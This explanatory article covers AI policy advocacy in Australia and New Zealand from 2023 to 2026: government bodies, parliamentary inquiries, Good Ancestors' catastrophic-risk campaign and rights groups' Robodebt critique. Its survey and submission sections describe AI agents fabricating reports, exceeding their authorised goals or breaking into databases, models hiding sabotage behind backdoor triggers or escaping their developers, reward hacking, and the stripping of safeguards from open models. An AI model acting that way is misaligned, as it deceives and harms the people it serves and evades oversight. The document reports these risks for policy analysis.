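# AI safety organisations and policy advocacy in Australia and New Zealand

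## How AI policy is made in Australia and New Zealand, and who tries to shape it

Australia and New Zealand have a small community of organisations that work to reduce the harm artificial intelligence (AI) may do, including charities, digital rights groups, research institutes, university centres, trade associations and unions. Companies in other countries build nearly all of the most advanced AI systems, so these organisations spend much of their effort asking governments to test AI systems, write rules for the companies that make them, or enforce existing rules. Between 2023 and 2026, the Australian federal government proposed binding rules for high-risk AI, dropped them, set up a body to test AI models, and in November 2026 announced a regulator for the companies that develop the most capable ones. New Zealand has kept to existing law and voluntary guidance.

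### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that Australian government documents define it in nearly the same way, as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. The term covers the newest flagship model from the American company OpenAI but not the software a bank runs to catch fraudulent payments, however well that software works. A model drops out of the category as better ones appear, so a law for frontier AI companies needs some further test of which companies it covers.

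Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI system to learn how to make a biological weapon. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney in mid-2026, the federal assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, distinguished these risks from near-term harms, such as a chatbot that is unsafe for children or an automated welfare decision that nobody can explain. He argued that near-term harms call for familiar consumer protection and regulation, while frontier risks require governments to act before the evidence is complete.

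Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Charlton's example was a boat-racing game from 2016. OpenAI researchers rewarded a program with points, and the program outscored every human player by driving in circles and hitting targets, without finishing the race.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises ministers and regulators about them. Examples include the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI), which began work in 2026. The Australian institute has no power to fine or license anyone. Charlton said that it works with regulators but is not a regulator itself.

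Technology-neutral law regulates conduct or harm whatever technology is involved. Under Australian consumer law, for instance, someone who buys a faulty AI product has the same protections as someone who buys a faulty kettle. A Treasury review reached that conclusion. *Keep Australians safe*, part of the Australian Government's National AI Plan of December 2025, relied on it to argue that existing law should remain the foundation for dealing with AI.

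### Ministers and departments

AI has been part of the industry portfolio for most of the period since Labor won office in May 2022. Ed Husic held the portfolio as Minister for Industry and Science until May 2025, and proposed the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024. Senator Tim Ayres succeeded him as Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, with Charlton as Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy. Ayres and Charlton announced the government's general AI strategy in a joint media release, *National AI Plan*, on 2 December 2025. Their officials work in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which also houses the AISI.

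In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, became directly involved in AI policy. The journalist Karen Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, described the pressures on him. State governments were competing for investment, and technology companies complained that policy lacked coherence. Labor was split between those who wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies and those who wanted to keep the technology tightly confined. Albanese set out a combined position in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. Computer Weekly reported him as saying that government had until then dealt with AI issue by issue and sector by sector.

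The same day, he created an Office of AI inside his own department. Its job, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, is to coordinate the design and legislation of the new Australian Standards for AI, a mandatory national framework that began with data centres and copyright. Ayres, Charlton and the industry department still work on AI alongside the office, so a group with a proposal about frontier AI now has to convince two departments.

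Other ministers oversee parts of AI policy. The Attorney-General is responsible for copyright and privacy, Treasury for consumer law, and Home Affairs for national security policy on AI. In a July 2026 list of consumer safety priorities, the Australian Government assigned workplace AI to the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations and a planned digital duty of care to the Minister for Communications. The duty would require AI companies to build in safety from the start. Two groups that lobby on AI safety may therefore deal with entirely different officials if one works on privacy and the other on biological weapons.

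### Routes into Australian policy

The most common route is a consultation, in which a department sets out what it is considering, invites written submissions for some weeks, and then advises its minister. In October 2026 the government opened one on the mandatory AI standards. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) lists power use, water, effects on the electricity grid and frontier model safety among the consultation's subjects. Submissions have the great advantage of reaching officials while they are still working out the rules, but the department chooses the questions. Officials also consult less formally, as in April 2026, when the industry department held information sessions on the new AISI for unions, industry groups, community advocates and non-government organisations.

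Parliamentary inquiries are more public. Either house of the federal parliament, or both together, can appoint a committee that takes submissions, questions witnesses and makes recommendations, which the government can reject. The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, and very different organisations wrote to it. *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024) came from a research centre on automated decision-making that brings together lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists. The Australian Information Industry Association, in its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024), supported regulation provided it stayed responsive as the technology changed, and put product innovation and productivity first among the aims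 regulation should serve.

The committee reported in November 2024. According to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, its main request was a new law covering high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, after the industry department had consulted 21 other agencies. By then the government had already decided in the National AI Plan to rely on existing law, which suggests the inquiry had little effect on the decision.

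Inquiries can also begin outside the government. In May 2026 the Senate referred AI and data centres to its environment and communications committee, on a motion by Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group, lodged a submission the following month. A sympathetic senator may be the easiest way for organisations to get a hearing when ministers do not share their views.

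The process can also move very fast. Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, and submissions closed on 14 September. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarised the committee's remit as ranging from productivity and workforce skills to copyright, deepfakes and national security. According to a petition on the website of GetUp, a campaigning organisation, this left only 16 working days to address 14 terms of reference, and the two major parties had probably decided the findings already. Such a short timetable favours organisations that have paid policy staff and a position already prepared.

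On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Four weeks later the government announced its frontier AI regulator. The committee's influence is hard to isolate, because both the letter and the announcement responded to an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal. The final report came out on about 24 November and made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported training advanced models in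 Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it.

Groups that want government funding rather than legislation can make a pre-budget submission. For the 2026–27 Budget, Treasury invited individuals, businesses and community groups to submit their priorities between 21 November 2025 and 30 January 2026 (*2026–27 Pre-Budget submissions*, 2025). Treasury publishes the non-confidential submissions only after the Budget, too late for rival groups to respond to them. Large organisations routinely use this route. The Business Council of Australia, which represents big companies, called for fiscal discipline and for policies that would attract capital and lift productivity in its *2026-27 Pre-Budget Submission*.

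Ministers also spend money between Budgets, and those decisions appear in the mid-year budget update, usually in December. They funded the AISI this way. MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025) reports that Ayres and Charlton announced it on 25 November 2025, and the Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* lists its funding as $29.8 million over four years, then $7.9 million a year. (Ministers had said $29.9 million, which matches the sum of the yearly figures, so the difference is probably rounding.) The update takes no submissions, so advocates have to persuade a minister beforehand. Anyone who waited for the pre-budget round to ask for an institute would have asked after the government had agreed to one.

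That makes ministers' offices an important route for influence, though the hardest to observe from outside. A meeting with a minister or adviser needs no public call for submissions and may leave no public trace. Public events are easier to observe. At the AI Safety Forum, Charlton thanked the organisers and acknowledged by name Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, and Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit research body. Both organisations were already working with the AISI. Such an event can show who has a working relationship with government, but not who has persuaded it to adopt a particular position.

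National Cabinet is the route least open to outsiders, who make no submissions to it and have to go through a premier or a state department. It consists of the Prime Minister, the six state premiers and the two territory chief ministers, and it matters for AI because the states control much of the planning system that data centres depend on. *Meeting of National Cabinet* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), the communiqué of 26 August, records the leaders' agreement to develop consistent standards for energy, water and land use, with federal legislation intended for early 2027. The AI part of the communiqué was almost entirely about data centres, which suggests that the forum is more useful to environmental groups than to groups concerned with dangerous models.

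### How New Zealand differs

New Zealand has one chamber of parliament, no states and a much smaller public service. Critics of the government therefore cannot turn to a second house with a different balance of parties to start an inquiry, and there is no equivalent of National Cabinet and no state government to try first. Proposals go to ministers, central departments or the select committees of the House of Representatives. Those committees take public submissions even on the budget. The Finance and Expenditure Committee invited comments on the government's budget priorities by 4 February 2026 (Scoop, *Have Your Say On The Budget Policy Statement 2026*), whereas in Australia Treasury made the equivalent call. Because fewer officials work on any one subject, a small group can reach the responsible person sooner, but that person is likely to have less time for a specialised field such as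 frontier AI. A government that prefers to leave existing law alone, as New Zealand's did in its AI strategy of July 2025, also faces fewer institutions that could challenge it.

### Who tries to shape policy

The organisations fall into five kinds:

- Catastrophic-risk advocates, such as Good Ancestors and the campaign Australians for AI Safety, want governments to prepare for very large harms from frontier AI.
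- Human rights and digital rights groups, such as Electronic Frontiers Australia, work on privacy, surveillance, discrimination and unfair automated decisions.
- Technical nonprofits, chiefly the Gradient Institute, study how AI systems fail and how organisations can build and run them responsibly.
- Universities and CSIRO carry out research and give expert evidence to governments and parliamentary committees.
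- Industry bodies and unions, such as the AIIA and the Business Council, represent the companies that sell or use AI and the people whose work it changes.

An organisation's type is a poor guide to what it will support. Good Ancestors used the 2024 Senate inquiry to "increase focus on the importance of AI safety", according to GAP's *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, but business also wanted a safety institute. ACS, the professional association for computing, reported that the Business Council and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had both called for one before the government agreed, and that Australians for AI Safety welcomed the decision. Unions supported the institute as a way to hold developers, often overseas, to Australian law, according to a statement carried in techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*.

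### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

- June 2023: Australia's industry department opens a consultation on safe and responsible AI.
- 26 March 2024: The Senate sets up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence.
- May 2024: Australia agrees to the Seoul commitments.
- September 2024: Husic proposes mandatory guardrails.
- July 2025: New Zealand publishes its AI strategy.
- 25 November 2025: Ayres and Charlton announce the AISI.
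- 2 December 2025: The Australian government releases the National AI Plan.
- 15 July 2026: Albanese announces the Australian Standards for AI and the Office of AI.
- September 2026: OpenAI informs the Australian government of the June breach of a Medicare portal.
- 10 November 2026: Albanese announces a regulator for frontier AI companies.

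## Catastrophic risk and the case made by Good Ancestors

Good Ancestors, also known as Good Ancestors Policy or GAP, is a small Australian charity that presses governments to prepare for very large risks, especially from AI. It was already making submissions on AI by July 2023. That October, in a submission to a New South Wales inquiry, Good Ancestors (2023) described itself as dedicated to reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Its later descriptions are milder. In May 2026 it told the Attorney-General's office it was a not-for-profit focused on intergenerational fairness, in an email that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law. Its underlying concern seems to be the same, since it still warns that humans could lose control of AI.

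Good Ancestors' chief executive, Greg Sadler, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, including senior posts in counter-terrorism, cyber security and the COVID-19 response. According to the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Greg Sadler*, he took over policy advocacy that his colleague Nathan Ashby had carried out with a grant from the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a funding appeal on the website Manifund, Good Ancestors said that about 80% of its effort went to AI safety. Its job advertisement *Policy Officer* lists other causes, including pandemic prevention and "systemic reform". For example, Good Ancestors has sought wider tax deductions for donations to animal welfare and catastrophic risk reduction.

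### How the group works on a proposal

The group first looks for a policy window, a period when a problem, a proposal and political interest coincide. It adapts existing research, much of it foreign, to Australian conditions and drafts a proposal. Then it campaigns publicly with allies (what it calls its "outside game") and briefs ministers, advisers and officials (its "inside game"). Its long-running proposal on synthetic DNA went through all these steps.

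Australian laboratories can order custom DNA from overseas manufacturers. The leading manufacturers check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens, but someone following instructions from an AI system could buy from one that does not. Other governments were already moving towards compulsory screening. Good Ancestors found that Australia could require screening without new legislation, because the Director of Biosecurity can attach conditions to imported biological material under the import permit system, known as BICON. It put the idea to the Senate inquiry in 2024. In July 2025 the United States government endorsed screening in its AI Action Plan, and Good Ancestors wrote to Charlton's office the same day. It sent a briefing paper after a meeting at Parliament House in November, and Charlton's adviser replied that they had raised the matter with the department.

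On 4 May 2026 the campaign Australians for AI Safety, which Good Ancestors helps to organise, wrote to the agriculture minister, Julie Collins. More than 125 people signed the letter, including the federal MP Kate Chaney, the philosopher Toby Ord and the chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, John Pane. They asked Collins to require screening for every imported order, run background checks on people importing higher-risk material, and review the whole system. Two years after the Senate submission, import permits still did not require screening.

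Good Ancestors has claimed several successes, some of which it says it cannot describe in public. Part of its evidence is that officials mention having heard similar ideas from other people, but this is weak evidence because officials would hear a common idea from several people anyway. The released emails are better evidence of access. On 24 November 2025, the day before ministers announced the AISI, Charlton's office asked for a call, and within hours the group had supplied a quotation praising such an institute. The office evidently wanted the group's endorsement, but that does not show who had persuaded whom.

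### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 white paper

Australians for AI Safety began in July 2023, during the industry department's consultation on safe and responsible AI, with an open letter to Husic. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), the signatories made four requests:

- recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI
- address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside known ones
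- work with other countries on international governance
- support research into AI safety.

Sadler acted as a spokesperson. Good Ancestors also ran workshops to help people write their own submissions, and about 50 people had attended by the time the letter appeared. Roughly 75% said they were likely to make a submission, though some may not have followed through. About 70% said they probably would not have made one otherwise. Sadler again helped people write submissions, this time for the government's consultation on mandatory guardrails, at a workshop advertised in Effective Altruism Sydney's *Help Shape Australia's AI Laws*. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks ways to do the most good with limited resources, and its Australian members have been among Good Ancestors' early supporters.

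In its own 2023 submission, summarised in Good Ancestors' *Safe and Responsible AI*, the charity asked for more than the letter did. It wanted an Australian laboratory to assess AI models and build safe ones, and a legal system that held people accountable for harm their AI systems caused. By the 2024 Senate inquiry, the proposed laboratory had become a proposed safety institute, which would evaluate advanced systems, drive research and work with its foreign counterparts. More than 40 Australian experts backed an institute in a joint submission, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*.

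After Ayres and Charlton took over the industry portfolio in 2025, campaigners sent them a white paper covering 2025 to 2028. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* lists the campaigners' main requests as a safety institute and an AI Act. They also asked the government to host the next international AI summit and revise its voluntary safety standard for business. Sadler made a largely economic case to the new ministers, arguing that Australians would not adopt AI they did not trust and that greater trust could be worth billions. This gave an industry minister a reason to act even if they were not convinced of catastrophic risk. But a government could raise trust with privacy rules or clearer labelling without addressing the risk from biological weapons.

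### Whether frontier AI could soon cause a catastrophe

Good Ancestors argues that frontier AI could soon help cause a catastrophe, that no Australian body is responsible for preventing one, and that Australia can reduce the danger even though the developers are abroad.

For the first, it relies heavily on what developers say about their own products. In August 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI issued similar warnings about GPT-5. Early that year, Sadler's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* had said that transformative AI (usually defined as systems with an impact comparable to that of electricity) could realistically arrive during the next term of government. The May 2026 letter on DNA cited a test in which an AI model beat 94% of experts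 at troubleshooting virology procedures, and a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found safeguards in only 3%.

A sceptic can reply that none of this shows a catastrophe is near. The virology test measured answers to questions, and the letter includes the caveat that an attacker still needs materials. Good Ancestors was one of the few civil society groups to contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an international review of the science of AI risk, and it offered to brief every federal MP and senator on the findings. In its summary for Charlton's office, the group acknowledged that some researchers think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others consider such scenarios implausible.

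Since the 2023 letter, the group has consistently argued that governments should prepare for uncertain risks when the possible harm is large enough. Charlton took the same view of frontier risks in his 2026 speech. The argument is persuasive for precautions such as DNA screening, which would cost little even if the danger turned out to be small. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on expensive precautions.

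### Who is responsible for general-purpose AI

The second premise is that in 2025 no Australian regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model that could help one user write an essay and another plan a cyberattack. The Therapeutic Goods Administration deals with AI in medical devices, and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority with AI in aircraft.

The Australian Government took a different view in the National AI Plan, which left each regulator to find and address AI harms in its own field. This position has some merit, since a biological attack would fall under biosecurity law and a hack under criminal law, and the DNA proposal depends on a power that officials already hold. Good Ancestors replies that such laws mostly apply once a dangerous model is in use, and that none required a developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release. In an October 2025 email to Charlton's office,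 it complained that Treasury had used a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture as the worked example of AI risk in its review of consumer law.

Good Ancestors' main evidence for this premise is an expert survey, the AI Legislation Stress Test, published on 19 August 2025. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had called for a pause on mandatory guardrails until a gap analysis showed which risks existing law missed. Good Ancestors offered the survey as a first attempt at that analysis. The Stress Test surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. For each of five threats, they rated whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred. The threshold for moderate harm was about nine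 deaths or $20 million in economic cost. The results below come from a later submission, Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025).

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least 55% likely within five years | At least 41 deaths or $200 million in damage, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents: an AI agent fails at its task or fabricates results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agents: an AI agent pursues a goal the user did not set | 80% | 47% | 43% |
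| Open-weight misuse: someone strips the safeguards from a published model | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Dangerous capabilities: a model helps people carry out attacks | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control: a model escapes its developer | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The often-quoted range of 78 to 93 percent therefore covers answers to five separate questions. The threats that most experts thought likely differed from those they thought worst. More than half believed that loss of control would kill over 1,000 people or cost over $20 billion if it happened, but fewer than one in five thought even moderate harm from it was likely.

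The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) uses the survey's own wording and reports that experts judged government "measures" inadequate. Australians for AI Safety's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), reports that they found current "laws" inadequate. The difference matters because an expert who wanted a better-funded testing body but no new legislation would also have rated measures as inadequate. The choice of experts matters too, because people who work on AI safety are more likely than other specialists to find the government's efforts inadequate. Contributors quoted in the press release include Alexander Saeri, who had helped Good Ancestors coordinate the 2023 submissions, and Justin Olive, head of AI safety at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. The survey is good evidence that informed people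 saw a gap in mid-2025, before the AISI existed, but its percentages do not describe Australian experts in general.

### What Australia can do about foreign developers

Charlton seems to have challenged the third premise in person. After meeting him in July 2025, Good Ancestors sent an answer to what it called the minister's provocation, arguing that Australia was not powerless. But a Californian company can ignore an Australian rule if it would lose little by leaving the Australian market, and the rule does nothing about a model that escapes at a foreign laboratory before release.

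The group replied that Australia has a reputation for leadership in car, drug and aviation safety, and that its aviation law includes internationally agreed standards. An AI Act could work the same way. A minister or regulator would adopt recognised safety standards through delegated legislation (detailed rules made under an Act), and developers would have to meet them. Over time this might lead to a treaty like the Chicago Convention, which governs international civil aviation.

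In 2026 the group also began to treat access to Australia as something to bargain with. Before a visit by the American AI company Anthropic in March, it prepared a brief that favoured some form of copyright exemption for AI training, and admitted to Charlton's office that this was a "slightly uncomfortable landing" for an organisation that usually asks for more regulation. By May it had a full proposal. Companies would pay for a permit to train models in Australia, let rights holders opt out and meet the government's expectations for data centres, while a separate public fund supported Australian creators. The parliamentary committee's October proposal on early access to new models applied the same approach to security.

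These replies are convincing for anything that has to pass through Australia, such as imported DNA, local data centres and products sold to Australians. Australia has much less leverage over loss of control, which the experts rated as the most damaging of the five threats. Writing in The Strategist, the survey team suggested that Australia urge the United States and China to slow their AI race, as it had urged restraint in the nuclear arms race, though it is unclear whether either country would listen.

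### The cyber security submission of August 2025

Ten days after releasing the survey, Good Ancestors used it in a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, which was planning Horizon 2, the next stage of Australia's 2023–2030 cyber security strategy. The group had already warned, in an October 2024 submission summarised in its *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, that AI would make attackers far more capable. It now objected that Horizon 2 extended to 2028 but mentioned AI only briefly and in general terms.

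The submission treats the five threats as security problems. For example, a company might trust an AI agent to check its defences and receive a fabricated report that they are sound. Another agent, asked to do market research, might break into a confidential database. The second example looks prescient now that an OpenAI agent has breached an Australian government website, although a data breach is much less serious than a mass-casualty attack. On open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, the group cited research in which models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests as released and about 95% after researchers removed their safeguards. Once an open-weight model is published, its developer cannot recall or repair it.

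Good Ancestors made ten recommendations in response to these risks. The first was a safety institute with technical staff and no regulatory powers, so that Australia would not have to rely on tests by foreign governments or the developers themselves. The second was an AI Act that would require leading developers to publish their safety frameworks and the results of risk assessments for each model. It would also hold open-weight models to a higher standard than closed ones because their flaws are permanent. The higher standard is sensible given the research on safeguards, but it would not stop a foreign developer from releasing a model online for anyone to download. The group's seventh recommendation addresses that problem better. It calls for global agreements, which could include limits on what AI systems are able to do.

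Other recommendations dealt with government operations. Agencies buying AI would check for risks that ordinary software does not pose, such as a model that behaves well in testing but sabotages its user when a hidden trigger appears. Emergency planners would write a crisis plan for AI, separate from the one for cyberattacks. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act would cover every data centre that trains or runs AI models, an idea Good Ancestors later developed in *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*. The group also wanted the government to publish predictions about AI progress and tighten controls if AI advanced faster than predicted, perhaps by temporarily restricting the most capable systems.

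Good Ancestors asked the government to support Australian AI security companies through grants and purchasing, and named Mileva Security Labs and Harmony Intelligence as examples. Mileva had helped with part of the submission, and Harmony's chief executive had testified beside Sadler in 2024 in favour of a safety institute. Both companies may well deserve support, but they stood to gain from the recommendation, so it warrants some caution.

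### The regulator announced in 2026

The government agreed to the first recommendation within three months, when it announced the AISI. It rejected the second in December 2025, then moved partway towards it in November 2026. Good Ancestors does not appear to have commented prominently in public on the proposed regulator, or on any evidence it gave to the 2026 parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that companies will have to report AI security breaches and that frontier models will face independent checks. Good Ancestors had pressed Charlton's office for incident reporting a year earlier, after Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The group was more flexible about who should enforce the rules, and its cyber submission would have let either a new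 AI regulator or the minister set binding standards.

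## Human rights advocates and their differences with catastrophic-risk advocates

Human rights and digital rights organisations in Australia also want binding rules for AI, but mostly because of harm that is already happening. For them, a typical AI harm is an unfair, opaque or unlawful decision about an identifiable person. For example, a bank's software rejects a loan application and nobody can tell the applicant why. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), written for the Australian Human Rights Commission, used the term "AI-informed decision making" for the use of AI in decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on individuals.

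Some groups define harm more broadly. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) includes harm to whole groups, such as predictive policing that amounts to racial profiling, and systems that repeat stereotypes from old data. It also covers deepfakes and facial recognition, which can hurt people without anyone making a formal decision about them.

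### Robodebt

Robodebt, an automated debt recovery scheme that the federal government ran from 2015 to 2019, shaped the Australian debate. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period. The Department of Human Services divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the person did not explain the difference, the system treated the average as real income and raised a debt.

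Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then lost the job and lived on benefits from January to June. The employer reported $13,000 for the financial year. Robodebt averaged this over 26 fortnights, so the student appeared to have hidden $500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. An expert witness explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

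The department had compared tax and welfare records before, but its staff reviewed only about 20,000 files a year and could ask employers for details. The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments and left recipients to disprove them. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, people had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials could have expected the system to average most people's income automatically.

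Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. He also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that in June 2026 he approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants to share.

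Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with social security law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The Ombudsman, the information commissioner's office and the appeals tribunal all failed to stop the scheme.

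Two of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) dealt directly with automation. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services, with a clear path to review, plain explanations and published algorithms, and a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendations or agreed to them in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

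Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as a lawyer pointed out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Its calculation was simple division, and people were responsible for the dishonesty. Automation let the department apply an unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed the staff who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. The case is therefore a strong argument for rules on all automated decisions, but a weaker one for a law that covers only AI.

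### The main organisations and what they ask for

The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent statutory body, made 38 recommendations in a 2021 report that followed three years of consultation, according to its *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021). Under the recommendations, a federal agency would have to carry out a human rights impact assessment, consult the public and check that legislation authorised the system before using AI for administrative decisions. It would also have to tell people when AI had played a material part in a decision, be able to give reasons, and let an independent tribunal reconsider the outcome. Companies would have to notify people too, but the government would only encourage them to do impact assessments. The report also proposed a moratorium on facial recognition and other biometric technology in high-risk decisions until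 there were better legal protections.

According to Brookes in *AI Act needed to protect human rights*, the government of the day ignored the report. Two years later the Commission called for an AI Act and a dedicated regulator. It still wanted mandatory guardrails in April 2026, four months after the government abandoned them (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Technology*, 2026).

Edward Santow, who was Human Rights Commissioner when the 2021 report came out, now directs the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) with Nicholas Davis. Two colleagues from the Commission, Sophie Farthing and Lauren Perry, wrote the institute's submission on mandatory guardrails with him and Sarah Sacher. According to the submission (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024), Santow also belonged to the government's temporary expert group on high-risk AI. The institute has concentrated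 on making existing law work. In the institute's *Australia's National AI Plan* (2025), Santow and Davis praised the plan's attention to workers and communities, but pressed ministers to speed up privacy and consumer law reform and to explain how they would support regulators.

Digital Rights Watch, a charity founded in 2016, is more combative. In its *Media Release* (2025), it complained that the same plan "folds to Big Tech", although it welcomed the promise of stronger regulators. In its 2024 submission, the group asked for a federal Human Rights Act, an overhaul of the Privacy Act, and individual rights to opt out of automated decisions, appeal against them and receive an explanation. It also wanted a new regulator that could inspect AI systems, order developers to retrain them and restrict their use. Its best argument for a regulator is probably that people usually have to bring their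 own claims under existing discrimination and consumer law, and someone who does not know that software rejected them is unlikely to bring one.

Digital rights groups have made ambitious demands despite their volunteer-sized budgets. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023) wanted the government to pay compensation and exemplary (punitive) damages when its failures to automate safely harmed people. It also wanted the law to ban uses of AI that pose an "unacceptable risk". When the government decided against a dedicated AI law in December 2025, the group objected that business opportunities had been put before public safety and digital rights (IT Brief Australia, *Australia's AI plan criticised for business focus over safety & rights*, 2025).

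The automated decision-making centre ADM+S is more cautious. In a submission on AI regulation, it offered qualified support for risk-based rules because they can prevent harm at the design stage instead of leaving victims to sue afterwards. It warned that such rules would succeed only if Australia also fixed the gaps in its laws and in its capacity to enforce them.

### Whether catastrophic risk displaces present harm

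Digital Rights Watch urged the 2024 Senate committee not to be distracted by "longtermist hype, fearmongering and speculative fiction". (Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority.) The organisation argued that more than a decade of case studies already showed how AI causes harm, so Australia could move on to fixing the problems.

This part of the debate mostly comes from overseas. Digital Rights Watch supported its point with two American magazine articles, and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder version of the argument in Europe. One Australian example is a 2023 commentary from UTS, which raised the question of who would be responsible if a text generator falsely reported that someone had been in prison. It was published days after OpenAI's Sam Altman and other industry leaders signed a statement on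 the risk of extinction.

In its 2023 federal submission, Good Ancestors called for risk management to cover misinformation and algorithmic bias as well as catastrophe. That October, it asked New South Wales to restrict "undress" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

The history of rights reform also counts against the displacement argument. The Commission's proposals stalled in 2021, well before the campaign on catastrophic risk began in Australia. In 2025 rights reform competed mainly with economic growth. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* objected that the Productivity Commission accepted speculative benefits from AI while doubting harms that Australians were already experiencing. Displacement remains possible inside a small body such as the AISI, where staff who are testing models for biological risks cannot study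 welfare software at the same time. Its head, Kate Conroy, has said that it will work on both immediate and frontier harms (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*).

### Whether the forecasts are credible

Digital Rights Watch described existential risk as a far-future hypothetical. Some people who worry about extinction agree that present systems do not pose that risk. In *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, the Australian blogger simplythought told the 2024 inquiry that the danger would come from later systems that could copy themselves and outperform people at nearly every task.

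An expert writing in The Conversation defended the forecasts by citing surveys in which machine learning researchers gave a median probability of about 5% to extinction-level outcomes this century. The surveys show that some researchers share the activists' concern, but the figure may not be accurate, since no one has a track record of predicting human extinction.

Forecasts about the near future are easier to check. In its New South Wales submission, Good Ancestors quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told US senators in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. Google's and OpenAI's warnings of August 2025 suggest that he was at least right about the direction, though reaching a warning threshold is well short of supplying all the missing steps.

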